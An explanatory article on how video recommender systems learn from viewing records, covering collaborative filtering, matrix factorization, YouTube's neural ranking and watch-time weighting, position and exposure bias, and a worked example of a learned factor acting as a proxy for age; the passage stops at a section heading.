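# How trained recommenders use shared viewing behaviour to promote videos, and why their choices are hard to explain

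## From written rules to models trained on viewing records

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. On a video platform, the list fills the homepage, the feed or the panel of suggestions beside the video now playing. In a post titled *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube reports that recommendations drive more of its viewing than channel subscriptions or search do. Platforms once relied largely on rules that engineers wrote. They now rely largely on models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets to fit records of past behaviour. Each of these engagement records shows that the platform offered a video to a viewer, and what the viewer then did.

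### Rules and models

A hand-written rule is an engineer's instruction about what to recommend, such as "Show recent uploads from the channels this viewer subscribes to, newest first." Anyone who can read this rule can tell that a video appeared because the viewer subscribes to the channel and the channel posted it recently. But a rule covers only what its writer thought of. This one shows an empty page to a viewer without subscriptions, and it never recommends jazz to a viewer who would enjoy it but subscribes only to tennis channels.

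Rules can be more elaborate than this. An essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes EdgeRank, the formula that ordered Facebook's feed in 2010. It combined an affinity score (how much the reader was likely to care about the poster) with a weight for the type of item, and it lowered an item's priority with age. In an invented example, a photo with a type weight of 2, posted four hours ago by a friend with an affinity of 8, would score 8 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4. A text post with a weight of 1, posted an hour ago by an acquaintance with an affinity of 3, would score 3, so the older photo would come first. Engineers wrote the formula for affinity and set the type weights by hand. The weight for photos was the same for every reader.

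A trained model learns such judgements from data. Engineers still decide what the model should predict and what information it uses, but a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit the recorded behaviour. If photos hold one reader's attention and event notices hold another's, the fitted parameters reflect both preferences without any code written about photos. Facebook replaced EdgeRank with this kind of machine learning. YouTube says that its system has no "recipe book" to follow and draws on more than 80 billion pieces of information a day.

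### Training in outline

Training repeats the same few steps for one example after another. Each example comes from the engagement records and has a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as a click, a like or the number of seconds watched. The model predicts the label using its current parameters, which usually start out as random numbers. The computer then measures the error, the gap between prediction and label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

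To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model represents each viewer by one number and each video by another, and multiplies them to predict the chance of a watch. A viewer at 0.5 and a video at 0.8 give a prediction of 0.40. If the viewer watches, the label is 1 and the error is 0.60. A common training method adjusts each number in proportion to the error times the other number. With a step size of 0.1, the viewer's number rises by 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.048, to 0.548, and the video's number rises by 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.03, to 0.83. The prediction for this pair is now about 0.45, slightly closer to the label. The video's number is also used in the predictions for all other viewers, so one person's viewing slightly changes what the system will offer them.

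Real models use longer lists of numbers. The list that represents a viewer or video is called its embedding, and it usually contains a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. People often picture an embedding as a point in a space where nearby points represent similar tastes or similar videos.

Collaborative filtering predicts what a viewer will like from the behaviour of other viewers with overlapping viewing records. In YouTube's example, a viewer likes certain tennis videos, and other people who like the same videos also enjoy jazz. The system may then recommend jazz to this viewer, who has never played a jazz video on the site. It can do this without any information about what tennis or jazz is.

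No platform can carefully score every video while a page loads, so large systems work in two stages. Retrieval cuts millions of videos to hundreds or thousands of candidates, and it can be rough as long as it keeps the good ones. Ranking then scores each candidate for one viewer and orders the list.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

In discussions of recommenders, "proxy" has two largely unrelated meanings. The first is a proxy label, a measurable outcome that engineers train a model to predict in place of the one they want. A platform may want satisfied viewers who come back next month, but logs don't record satisfaction, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, there is no good way to connect a single decision about what to show with its long-term effect. Clicks and viewing times are available within minutes for every video shown, so engineers train on those instead.

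YouTube has changed its proxy labels several times. It first used clicks, but by 2011 it had noticed that a click does not show that anyone watched. For example, a person looking for Wimbledon highlights might open many videos of fans talking about the match in their bedrooms before finding any tennis. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so the company trained another model to predict the answers that everyone else would have given, and it checks those predictions against real answers that it keeps out of the training.

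The other kind of proxy, a proxy feature, is a quantity inside the model that stands in for a taste or trait the data doesn't record. In the arithmetic above, if viewers with high numbers tend to finish jazz videos, the number works as a measure of a liking for jazz, although no engineer defined it that way. The same can happen with traits that a company would rather not use. Some Netflix customers complained that the company seemed to match the thumbnails it showed them to their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, both claims can be true, because viewing history reflects race to some degree and a model that personalises by history can reconstruct something close to the category.

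The proxy label and the proxy features can fail independently. When YouTube trained on clicks and misleading thumbnails flourished, the problem was the proxy label; the model may have predicted clicks very well. When an adult gets cartoons for a week because a niece borrowed the tablet, the label may be sensible, but the proxy features now describe a mixture of two people. An engineer can state the proxy label and a critic can dispute it, but finding out what a proxy feature stands for takes an investigation.

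### What promoting a video amounts to

A recommender normally scores a viewer and a video together. It usually has no separate step for deciding that a video is good and then finding it an audience. Suppose that on one day retrieval makes a cooking video a candidate for two million viewers, and ranking places it high enough to appear on the screens of 3 per cent of them. The video gets 60,000 showings, each the result of ranking it against the other videos available to that viewer. "The platform promoted it" is shorthand for the total. In 2008, by contrast, YouTube's homepage ranked videos by number of views and gave everyone much the same list, so promotion applied to a video as a whole.

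On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the items recommended to them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. On TikTok the figure is a little over 5 per cent. The essay argues that the systems are nonetheless accurate in the aggregate, in that they are good at finding both posts that will please very many people and niche posts that will please a few.

Some interventions act on a video for all viewers at once. YouTube employs people to judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline" (close to breaking its rules, or spreading misinformation), trains classifiers to copy those judgements across the site, and demotes videos that the classifiers mark as borderline. After it began doing so in 2019, US viewers spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. In Facebook's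 2018 system, a trained model predicted the chance of a like, a comment or a reshare, and a formula added up these predictions using weights that people had chosen. Hand-written rules have therefore survived around the trained core to varying degrees, and X, formerly Twitter, has since removed the hand-made features from its ranking model.

### From GroupLens to deep networks

Collaborative filtering is older than online video. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described a system for Usenet, a network of discussion boards with more than 8,000 groups. Usenet readers could already write rules by hand in a "kill file", which listed authors or subjects to hide. GroupLens instead collected readers' ratings of articles from 1 to 5 and based its predictions on the assumption that people who agreed before will probably agree again. The ratings form a table, with people across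 the top and articles down the side. Most of the cells are empty, and the system's task is to predict the missing ratings.

The paper gives an example with four readers. Ken's past ratings match Meg's perfectly (a correlation of +1), bear no relation to Nan's (0), and tend to run opposite to Lee's (a negative correlation). Meg rates a new article highly and Lee rates it low. Both ratings raise the prediction for Ken, because he usually disagrees with Lee. Nan has partly agreed with Lee in the past, so her prediction is lower, at 3.75. Anyone with the table of ratings could check these predictions by hand. Resnick and colleagues also logged how many seconds people spent on each article, a measure close to what YouTube would later call watch time, but did not yet use it.

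Comparing customers with one another takes a lot of computation when there are tens of millions of them. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) described a program that compared products instead, for a shop with more than 29 million customers and several million products. For each item, the program went through the customers who had bought it, noted what else they had bought, and computed a similarity for each pair of items, commonly the cosine of the angle between their lists of buyers. For plain bought-or-not records, the cosine is the number of shared buyers divided by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer counts. If 100 people bought one book, 400 bought another and 50 bought both, the similarity is 50 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.25. A bestseller with 40,000 buyers might share 60 with the first book, but their similarity would be only 60 ÷ √(100 × 40,000)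 = 0.03, because many people buy bestsellers whatever else they read.

Amazon computed this table in advance, so to make recommendations it only had to look up items similar to those a customer had bought. The method worked with as few as two or three purchases. Linden and colleagues contrasted it with searching for more by the same author or director, which tended to produce suggestions that were too general or too narrow. The method was a form of collaborative filtering, so no editor decided which books belonged together. Amazon could still offer customers a page showing why it had recommended an item, but the table did not explain why that item went with their earlier purchases.

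Recommenders began to lose that readability with the Netflix Prize, a contest that opened in 2006 and offered a million dollars for the best improvement in predicting film ratings. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives the size of the data as about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 people of some 18,000 films. A full table would have had more than eight billion cells, so about 99 per cent of it was blank. Matrix factorization became the dominant technique. It gives every person and every film a short list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they roughly reproduce the known ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky concluded in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009) that the contest had shown it to be superior to the older methods of comparing neighbours. The positions in these lists are latent factors, which Koren and Bell, in a chapter on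 collaborative filtering, describe as "automatically inferred from user feedback". A factor may correspond to comedy or action, but the model stores it only as an unnamed position in the list. The winning entry blended many methods. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, Netflix adopted variants of two of them and judged the rest not worth the effort.

Eleven Google employees described YouTube's system in the 2010 paper *The YouTube video recommendation system*. Greg Linden, who had by then left Amazon, highlighted its main disclosure in a blog post, *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011). YouTube had replaced a method based on random walks, in which a program follows random paths along the links that past viewing creates, with a variation of Amazon's item-to-item filtering. A year after the Netflix Prize ended, the largest video site was therefore using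 counts of what people watched together, which an engineer could still look up. The amount of computation required may be part of the explanation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that matrix factorization was feasible for Netflix's 18,000 titles but not for billions of constantly arriving posts.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) then reported dramatic gains from using deep neural networks, models that pass their inputs through several layers of adjustable numbers called parameters, for both retrieval and ranking. *Deep neural network models*, a page from a Google course for developers, describes the simplest form of such a network. It takes a viewer's watch history, along with details such as country and the time since the last watch, and outputs a probability for every video in the collection. With the co-viewing table, an engineer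 could see why jazz had followed tennis by finding the row and reading the count. In the network, the effect of those tennis videos passes through parameters that also shape the predictions for every other viewer.

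## How viewing records become training examples

Amazon's co-purchase table and YouTube's neural network both start from records of what people did. But a network can't learn from a raw log, so engineers first have to turn each logged event into a labelled training example.

### One impression, step by step

An impression is a single showing of one video to one viewer. Suppose a viewer opens YouTube on her phone on a Tuesday evening, and the third video on the homepage is a twelve-minute jazz piano lesson. She taps it, watches for 200 seconds and leaves. The log now holds her account number, the video's number, the time, the device, the position on the page, the tap and the 200 seconds. A program joins this entry to older ones and writes out a training example for the ranking model. The example might look like this:

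| Part of the example | Contents |
|---|---|
| Viewer's history | The last 50 videos she watched and her last 50 searches |
| Video | Its number, channel and length |
| Viewer and video together | Four earlier watches from this channel, the latest nine days ago; one earlier impression of this video, which she ignored |
| Context | Phone, Tuesday evening, country, third position |
| Label | Tapped; watched for 200 seconds |

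Covington and Adams fed hundreds of such inputs to YouTube's ranking model in 2016. The most important ones described how the viewer had previously interacted with the video being ranked and with similar videos. If the homepage recently showed her a video and she did not watch it, the model ranks that video lower the next time the page loads.

Apart from the label, a training example must contain only information from before the tap. Suppose a viewer watches the first three episodes of a series, and an engineer hides episode two and trains the model to guess it from the rest. The model can learn that people who have watched episode three have usually watched episode two, but this doesn't help it recommend episode two to someone who has just finished episode one. Covington and Adams therefore cut off each history just before the watch they wanted to predict. In live tests, this worked better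 than hiding a video at random.

YouTube's engineers also deliberately withheld the order of a viewer's recent searches from the model. If a viewer has just searched for Taylor Swift, the next video she watches will probably come from the results page, so a model that receives the search as its latest input will learn to reproduce that page. The reproduced results made a very poor homepage. The engineers therefore combined the words of recent searches into an unordered collection, which removed any indication of which search came last.

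The same tap yields an example for the retrieval model, which has to predict which video in the whole collection the viewer watched next. YouTube took this model's examples from every watch, including watches of videos embedded in other websites. If it had used only watches that came from its own recommendations, the model would have had difficulty recommending new videos. YouTube also took a fixed number of examples from each viewer, so that a small group of very heavy viewers could not dominate the training.

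### Watching as implicit feedback

Taps and viewing times are implicit feedback, behaviour from which engineers infer a preference. Star ratings, likes and survey answers are explicit feedback, because the viewer states the preference directly. YouTube had both in 2016, but Covington and Adams trained the retrieval model on completed watches because they were orders of magnitude more numerous than explicit feedback. An obscure video might have 300 completed watches but only two likes, which are too few to learn much from.

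Hu, Koren and Volinsky explained why such data need special treatment in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They were building a recommender for a digital television service from four weeks of records, covering about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. The records did not show dislikes, because someone who missed a programme may have disliked it, never heard of it or been out that evening. They were also noisy, since a television can be on while the viewer is asleep. More viewing did not always mean a stronger liking, because people may watch their favourite film once and a fairly pleasant series every week.

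Their solution was to split each observation into a preference and a confidence. Let r be the number of times a viewer watched a programme, so that 0.7 means 70 per cent of one showing and 2 means two full viewings. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero, and otherwise 0. The confidence is

c = 1 + αr

where α is a constant; Hu and colleagues found that 40 worked well. A programme that the viewer never watched has a preference of 0, with a confidence of only 1. If she watched 70 per cent of it, the preference is 1 and the confidence is 29. Two full viewings raise the confidence to 81.

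The model itself is a matrix factorization, like those of the Netflix Prize. Training adjusts the latent factors to make the following sum as small as possible, adding up over every pair of viewer and programme:

c × (p − prediction)²

A penalty also keeps the factors from growing too large. If the model predicts 0.5 for all three programmes above, the unwatched one adds 0.25 to the sum, the partly watched one 7.25 and the twice-watched one 20.25. Training therefore gives the most weight to the pairs with the most evidence. The unwatched programmes still matter because there are so many of them. Only about 32 million of the 5.1 billion possible pairs had any viewing, which leaves nearly 160 unwatched pairs for each watched one.

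Hu and colleagues tested the method by ranking all the programmes for each viewer, then checking how far down the list they had placed the new programmes that the viewer watched the following week. A random order would place these 50 per cent of the way down on average, and an order based on popularity alone placed them at 16.46 per cent. With 100 latent factors, a model that treated viewing counts as ratings reached 13.40 per cent. A model that used only whether the viewer had watched each programme reached 10.49 per cent, and adding the confidence weights improved this to 8.56 per cent.

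The test needed two adjustments, which show how much judgement goes into using "raw" behaviour as data. Some boxes had recorded the same programme for many hours a day, so the researchers used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula, in which each extra viewing adds less than the one before. They also gave less weight to programmes that followed the first one without a channel change. The third programme in a row counted for half, and the fifth for almost nothing.

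### Ignored videos and unseen videos

A model trained only on watches could get every example right by always predicting a watch, so it also needs negatives, which are examples labelled as not watched.

When the homepage offers a video and the viewer taps a different one, she gives weak evidence about her preferences, as she may not have noticed the first video or may have been saving it for later. If the platform has never offered her a video, her failure to watch it is hardly evidence at all. To save computation, Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched programme the same low confidence, but they suggested that a more careful model would treat a programme on an obscure channel differently from one the viewer probably knew about.

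YouTube's ranking model used ignored impressions as its negatives. The retrieval model has to choose from the whole collection, most of which any given viewer has never come across, so it needs negatives from there too. It gives every video i a score s(i) for the viewer, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of watching i next = e^s(i) ÷ (the sum of e^s(j) over all videos j)

With millions of videos, the sum has millions of terms, and the computer would have to recalculate it for each of hundreds of billions of examples. Negative sampling avoids this by drawing a few thousand videos, treating them as videos the viewer did not choose, and scaling up their contribution to represent the rest. If the collection holds a million videos and the program draws 5,000 with equal probability, each one represents 200. Covington and Adams reported that sampling several thousand negatives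 made training more than 100 times faster.

Negative sampling assumes that a video drawn this way is one the viewer would not have wanted. This is usually true, but the model cannot distinguish a video she would reject from one she has never come across. If she would happily watch 2,000 of the million videos, about 10 of her 5,000 negatives are videos she would have liked, and training pushes each of them slightly away from her.

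How the program draws the negatives also matters. Computers process training examples in batches, and a common shortcut is to use videos watched by other viewers in the same batch as negatives. Popular videos then appear as negatives far more often than obscure ones, so without a correction, training would penalise them for their popularity. *Learning RecSys through Papers*, an engineer's account of building a retrieval model, notes that a 2019 YouTube system used this shortcut and needed such a correction. The engineer instead drew negatives at random for each example.

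### Predicting seconds watched

For ranking, YouTube wanted to predict how many seconds of viewing an impression would produce on average, counting an ignored impression as zero. Its engineers used a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression works with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A 5 per cent chance of a watch, for example, means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053.

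The modification is to weight the examples. An ignored impression has a weight of 1, and a watched impression has a weight equal to the number of seconds watched. If 50 out of 1,000 impressions lead to watches averaging 200 seconds, the watched impressions have a total weight of 50 × 200 = 10,000, and the ignored ones have a total weight of 950.

Now take the simplest possible model, which gives all 1,000 impressions the same probability q. Logistic regression chooses the q that minimises

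−10,000 × log(q) − 950 × log(1 − q)

The minimum lies where 10,000 ÷ q equals 950 ÷ (1 − q). Rearranging gives the learned odds:

q ÷ (1 − q) = 10,000 ÷ 950 ≈ 10.5

The true average is 10,000 seconds over 1,000 impressions, or 10 seconds per impression, so the odds of 10.5 are close to the quantity YouTube wanted. The probability q is about 0.91, which is useless as an estimate of the 0.05 chance of a watch, so YouTube ignores it. The network's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, about 2.35 here, and the system raises e to that power to recover the odds.

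If P is the share of impressions that lead to a watch, the learned odds equal the true average watch time per impression multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − P). Covington and Adams, who described watches as a small fraction of YouTube's impressions, wrote this factor as roughly 1 + P. When P is 5 per cent, the estimate is about 5 per cent too high; at 20 per cent it is 25 per cent too high, and at 50 per cent it is double the true figure. A simulation in the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows this doubling. When half of 100,000 impressions led to watches of between 5 and 20 seconds, the method estimated 12.6 seconds per impression, against a true average of 6.3.

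The error can change the order of videos because it is not the same for all of them. It grows with P, so it favours videos that people often open and soon leave. Suppose 50 per cent of one video's impressions lead to a watch, lasting 20 seconds on average, and 5 per cent of another's do, lasting 300 seconds on average. The first video produces 10 seconds of viewing per impression and the second produces 15. The learned odds are 20 for the first and about 15.8 for the second, which puts them in the wrong order.

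The method also relies on a full count of ignored impressions. If engineers save computation by keeping only 50 of the 950, the odds rise to 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200. Giving each of the remaining 50 a weight of 19 restores the original odds.

Covington and Adams tested the weighting with pairs of impressions from the same page, one watched and one ignored. Whenever the model scored the ignored video higher, they counted the watched video's watch time as mispredicted. Training with equal weights, instead of weighting by seconds watched, increased mispredicted watch time by 4.1 per cent.

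### Exposure bias and position bias

Viewers can react only to what the platform shows them, so engagement records have a gap that weighting watches differently cannot fill. This distortion is called exposure bias. Suppose an early model recommends knitting videos only to people who have watched them before, and 10 per cent of those people tap. The log then contains plenty of evidence about how these viewers respond to knitting videos and none about anyone else. A later model trained on this log may overestimate the appeal of knitting videos to the general public, or it may continue not recommending them to people who would have watched them. Either way, its recommendations produce the next round of records.

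A related problem is position bias, the tendency to tap a video partly because it is near the top of a list. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, found that tap rates on YouTube's panel of suggestions fell steadily from the first position to the ninth. But the system had also put the videos it scored highest at the top, so the fall reflected both position and real differences in the videos' appeal.

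To remedy this, the engineers split the model into two parts. A large network scores the viewer and the video, and a small separate one receives the position and the type of device. The model adds the two scores and converts the total into a probability. If the large network gives a video −3.0 and the top position adds 0.8, the predicted chance of a tap is about 10 per cent. In a position that adds nothing, the same video has a chance of about 5 per cent. Training can therefore attribute the difference to the position without changing the video's own score. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing, so the engineers prepared the model by hiding the position in 10 per cent of training cases.

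Zhao and colleagues compared three versions in live experiments on YouTube. Simply adding position to the main network's inputs lowered engagement by 0.07 per cent. Training the main network to discard information about position raised it by 0.01 per cent, and using a separate small network for position raised it by 0.24 per cent. The separate network needs no random experiments, but because the best videos usually sit at the top, it may count some of their appeal as an effect of position. It also doesn't help videos that never reached the list.

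Showing videos at random deals with both problems more directly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *KuaiRand*, using Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks, each time the system prepared a list of videos for a selected viewer, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them with a video drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583. The viewers did not know about the replacements. The researchers logged 12 kinds of response, including taps, likes and viewing time.

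The resulting dataset illustrates how little an ordinary log covers. Over a month, 27,285 viewers received 322 million normal recommendations drawn from 32 million videos. Those viewers and videos make about 874 billion possible pairs, so the log covers at most 0.037 per cent of them, and earlier models chose which ones. The random part adds 1,186,059 impressions, or about 43 per viewer, and covers up to 0.57 per cent of the pairs between these viewers and the pool. Each video in the pool was shown on average 156 times to viewers whom no model had picked for it.

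Researchers can use such data to check whether a model trained on ordinary records still predicts well for videos that the recommender would not have chosen. Gao and colleagues published the dataset for that purpose but did not report how much tap rates or viewing times differed between random and normal impressions. The sample also favours heavy users, because the researchers began with more than 200,000 people and dropped everyone who had received fewer than ten random videos. Each random video replaces one that the system predicted the viewer would prefer, which helps explain why platforms limit such experiments.

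Page design also affects viewing records. Southern (2026), in *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*, reported that a redesign of YouTube's desktop homepage increased engagement with long videos, even though it showed fewer videos at once. A model trained on records from before and after the redesign could treat the effect of larger thumbnails as a change in viewers' tastes.

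### Signals and labels now in use

YouTube's help pages list eight primary signals: watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" selections, "Don't recommend channel" selections and satisfaction surveys. The homepage relies mainly on watch history, while suggestions for what to play next rely mainly on the current video. Viewers who have turned off watch history and have little earlier history see no recommendations on the homepage.

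In its guidance for people who make videos, YouTube groups evidence of a video's performance into appeal (whether people choose it or ignore it), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). Neither page gives weights or specifies which signals serve as inputs and which as labels. The list also changes. In October 2026, MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reported that the company would start prioritising originality when recommending Shorts, its short vertical videos.

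Short-video feeds have made the 2016 watch-time method harder to apply. Videos in these feeds start automatically, so there may be no tap to record, and nearly every impression has some viewing time. One workaround is to count only the rare views that pass a certain length as a "yes". *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes the viewing times that a model now has to fit. Many are close to zero because people swipe away at once, a few are very long, and there are separate peaks for quick skips, partial views, complete views and replays. A single predicted average can fall between the peaks, at a length that few people watch.

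Labels measured in seconds also favour long videos. Someone who finishes a 15-second clip produces a label of 15, while someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after 40 seconds produces a label of 40. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes one remedy, D2Q, which groups videos by length and fits a model within each group. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) replaces seconds with a rank among either other views of the same video or the same viewer's other views. If 70 per cent of the people who started the ten-minute video stayed longer than 40 seconds, the label for the 40-second view becomes 0.30. After converting the predictions back into viewing times, the researchers measured an average error of 18.05 with a simple network, against 19.76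 for D2Q and 21.23 for weighted logistic regression.

Viewing time remains a proxy label however well a model predicts it. Like YouTube, Meta surveys its viewers, and its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey asks randomly chosen viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that Meta's precision in identifying what people wanted to see rose from 48.3 to 63.2 per cent.

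As at YouTube, few people answer the questionnaire described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). Fewer than 2 per cent of the people who received it clicked "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", and they may not resemble the rest. Their answers broadly matched their behaviour, as they engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses questionnaire answers of this kind to check labels derived from behaviour, measuring how far the ranking those labels produce departs from the ranking the answers support.

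## How shared tastes emerge from the records: a worked example

Matrix factorization, the technique that dominated the Netflix Prize, turns a table of who watched what into a short list of numbers for each viewer and each video. With six viewers and four videos, the whole calculation can be done by hand. In this table, 1 means the viewer watched the video and 0 means they did not.

| | A | B | C | D |
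|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewer 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewer 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B are repair videos, and C and D are dance videos. The computer receives only the 24 ones and zeros, without any titles, topics or ages.

### Finding the two factors

Simon Funk, who popularised one version of the method during the contest, explained it by working backwards in *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007). In this example, that means starting with a column of six numbers, one for each viewer, and a row of four, one for each video. Multiplying every viewer's number by every video's number fills a new table the same size as the original. The task is to choose the numbers that bring the new table as close as possible to the original.

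One such column and its row make up one factor. With two factors, each viewer and each video has two numbers, and the score for a pair is

score = (viewer's first number × video's first number) + (viewer's second number × video's second number)

Mathematicians call this sum the dot product of the two lists. "As close as possible" means making the following sum as small as possible over all 24 cells:

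(table entry − score)²

No viewer in this table watched both kinds of video, so the best fit can use one factor for each group. The repair factor then depends only on viewers 1 to 3 and videos A and B. However, mixtures of the two factors would produce exactly the same scores.

To find it, we start by giving A and B a weight of 1 each. Each viewer's best-fitting number is the sum of the weights of the videos they watched, divided by the sum of the squares of both weights. Viewers 1 and 2 get (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and viewer 3 gets 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. We then keep the viewers' numbers fixed and apply the same rule to the videos. The squares of the viewers' numbers add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. All three viewers watched A, so its weight becomes (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 2.25 = 1.111. Only viewers 1 and 2 watched B, so its weight becomes (1 + 1) ÷ 2.25 = 0.889.

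B's weight is now 0.8 times A's. Repeating the two steps changes this ratio to 0.7826, then to 0.7810, and it soon settles at about 0.7808. Only the ratio matters, because doubling the videos' weights and halving the viewers' numbers would leave every score unchanged. By convention, the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes A's weight 0.788 and B's 0.615.

With this scaling, a viewer's repair number is simply the sum of the weights of the repair videos that viewer watched. It is about 1.40 for viewers 1 and 2, 0.788 for viewer 3, and 0 for the others. The dance factor has the same weights for C and D. Multiplying out gives these scores:

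| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers 1 and 2 | 1.106 | 0.864 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer 3 | 0.621 | 0.485 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewers 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.106 | 0.864 |
| Viewer 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.621 | 0.485 |

Viewer 3 has not watched B, C or D. The score for B is 0.788 × 0.615 = 0.485, while C and D both score 0, so the system would recommend B. The scores rank the videos, but they are not probabilities, since one of them is 1.106 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

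The recommendation comes from one of the model's errors in reproducing the table. Across the whole table, the squared errors add up to 0.877. The largest single errors are the scores of 0.485 where the table has 0, for viewer 3 with B and viewer 6 with D. With four factors, the model could reproduce the table exactly, but viewer 3's score for B would be 0 and the model would have nothing to recommend. With only two factors, it can't represent viewer 3 as an exception, so it treats viewer 3 as a weaker case of viewers 1 and 2.

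### The general formula

For star ratings, Koren and colleagues fitted only the cells that contained a rating. With a table of watches, the model has to fit the blanks as well, since they are its only negatives. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, give a general objective with three parts:

sum over watched pairs of (1 − score)²
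\+ w × sum over all pairs of score²
\+ λ × sum of the squares of all viewer and video numbers

The first part pulls the scores of watched videos towards 1. The second pulls all scores towards 0, with a strength w that engineers choose. The model predicts 1 for everything if w is zero, and 0 for everything if w is very large. For television records, Hu and colleagues balanced the two pulls with confidence weights instead.

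The third part is regularisation, a penalty on large numbers. It discourages overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents of its training records and then predicts new behaviour badly. Suppose the model for the six-viewer table may use four factors and minimises the plain squared error plus the penalty, with λ set to 0.7. The two weak factors that would have recorded viewers 3 and 6 as exceptions shrink to zero, leaving only the repair and dance factors, as limiting the model to two factors did before. Viewer 3's score for B is 0.326.

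This is why models can have far more factors than their records seem to justify. Rendle and colleagues got their best results on MovieLens, a set of 20 million film ratings averaging 73 per person, with 2,000 numbers for each person and each film. They attribute many poor results with matrix factorization to using too few factors.

Alternating least squares, the procedure used above, is one of two common ways to fit the formula. It holds the videos fixed and solves for the viewers, then holds the viewers fixed and solves for the videos. Each half is a standard problem with an exact solution, and no step can make the fit worse. The method also suits watch records, where the fit must account for every blank. The blanks contribute the same sums over the videos to every viewer's calculation, so a program can compute these sums once instead of processing each blank separately.

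Gradient descent instead makes a small correction after each example. In the earlier arithmetic, it raised a viewer's number of 0.5 by 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.048. With regularisation and a λ of 0.1, the rise is 0.1 × (0.60 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.043, because the penalty pulls the number slightly towards zero.

Practical versions usually add a term for each person and each item, so that the factors don't have to account for general popularity. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and a viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average. This gives an estimate of 3.9 stars before taking Joe's tastes into account. The factors then only need to account for the difference between 3.9 and Joe's actual rating.

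### How a taste becomes a proxy for age

Suppose that viewers 1 to 3 are all over 60 and viewers 4 to 6 are all under 30. The table doesn't include age, so the model stays the same. But anyone who knew a few of the viewers' ages could use the repair factor to guess the rest. A rule that puts everyone with a repair number above 0.5 in the older group is right for all six.

Training kept the repair factor because removing it would raise the total squared error from 0.877 to 5.438, not because the factor serves this purpose. If viewers 1, 4 and 5 were the older ones instead, training would produce exactly the same factor, and the rule would be right for only two of the six viewers.

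More exactly, a proxy feature is a learned quantity that training keeps because it helps to predict the label, and that can also be used to predict a trait that was never an input. Whether training keeps the feature depends on the engagement records, but how well it predicts the trait depends on who the viewers are, which the model has no information about. The same feature can therefore be a good proxy for age in one country and a poor one in another. It may also be a proxy for several traits at once. If the three repair viewers also all own their homes, the repair factor predicts home ownership just as well as it predicts age.

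If a model is trained only on viewing records, its proxy features cannot reveal a trait that leaves no trace in those records. Viewers 1 and 2 have identical rows, so the model gives them identical numbers. If one is left-handed and the other is not, no calculation on those numbers can show which viewer is left-handed.

Engineers can also give the model viewers' traits directly. Koren and colleagues describe a version that gives each known attribute, such as an age group or postcode, its own list of numbers and adds that list to the viewer's list. An engineer can find such an input in the code and remove it. The six-viewer model has no age input to remove, and its repair factor would keep separating the two age groups.

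### The factors in the Netflix data

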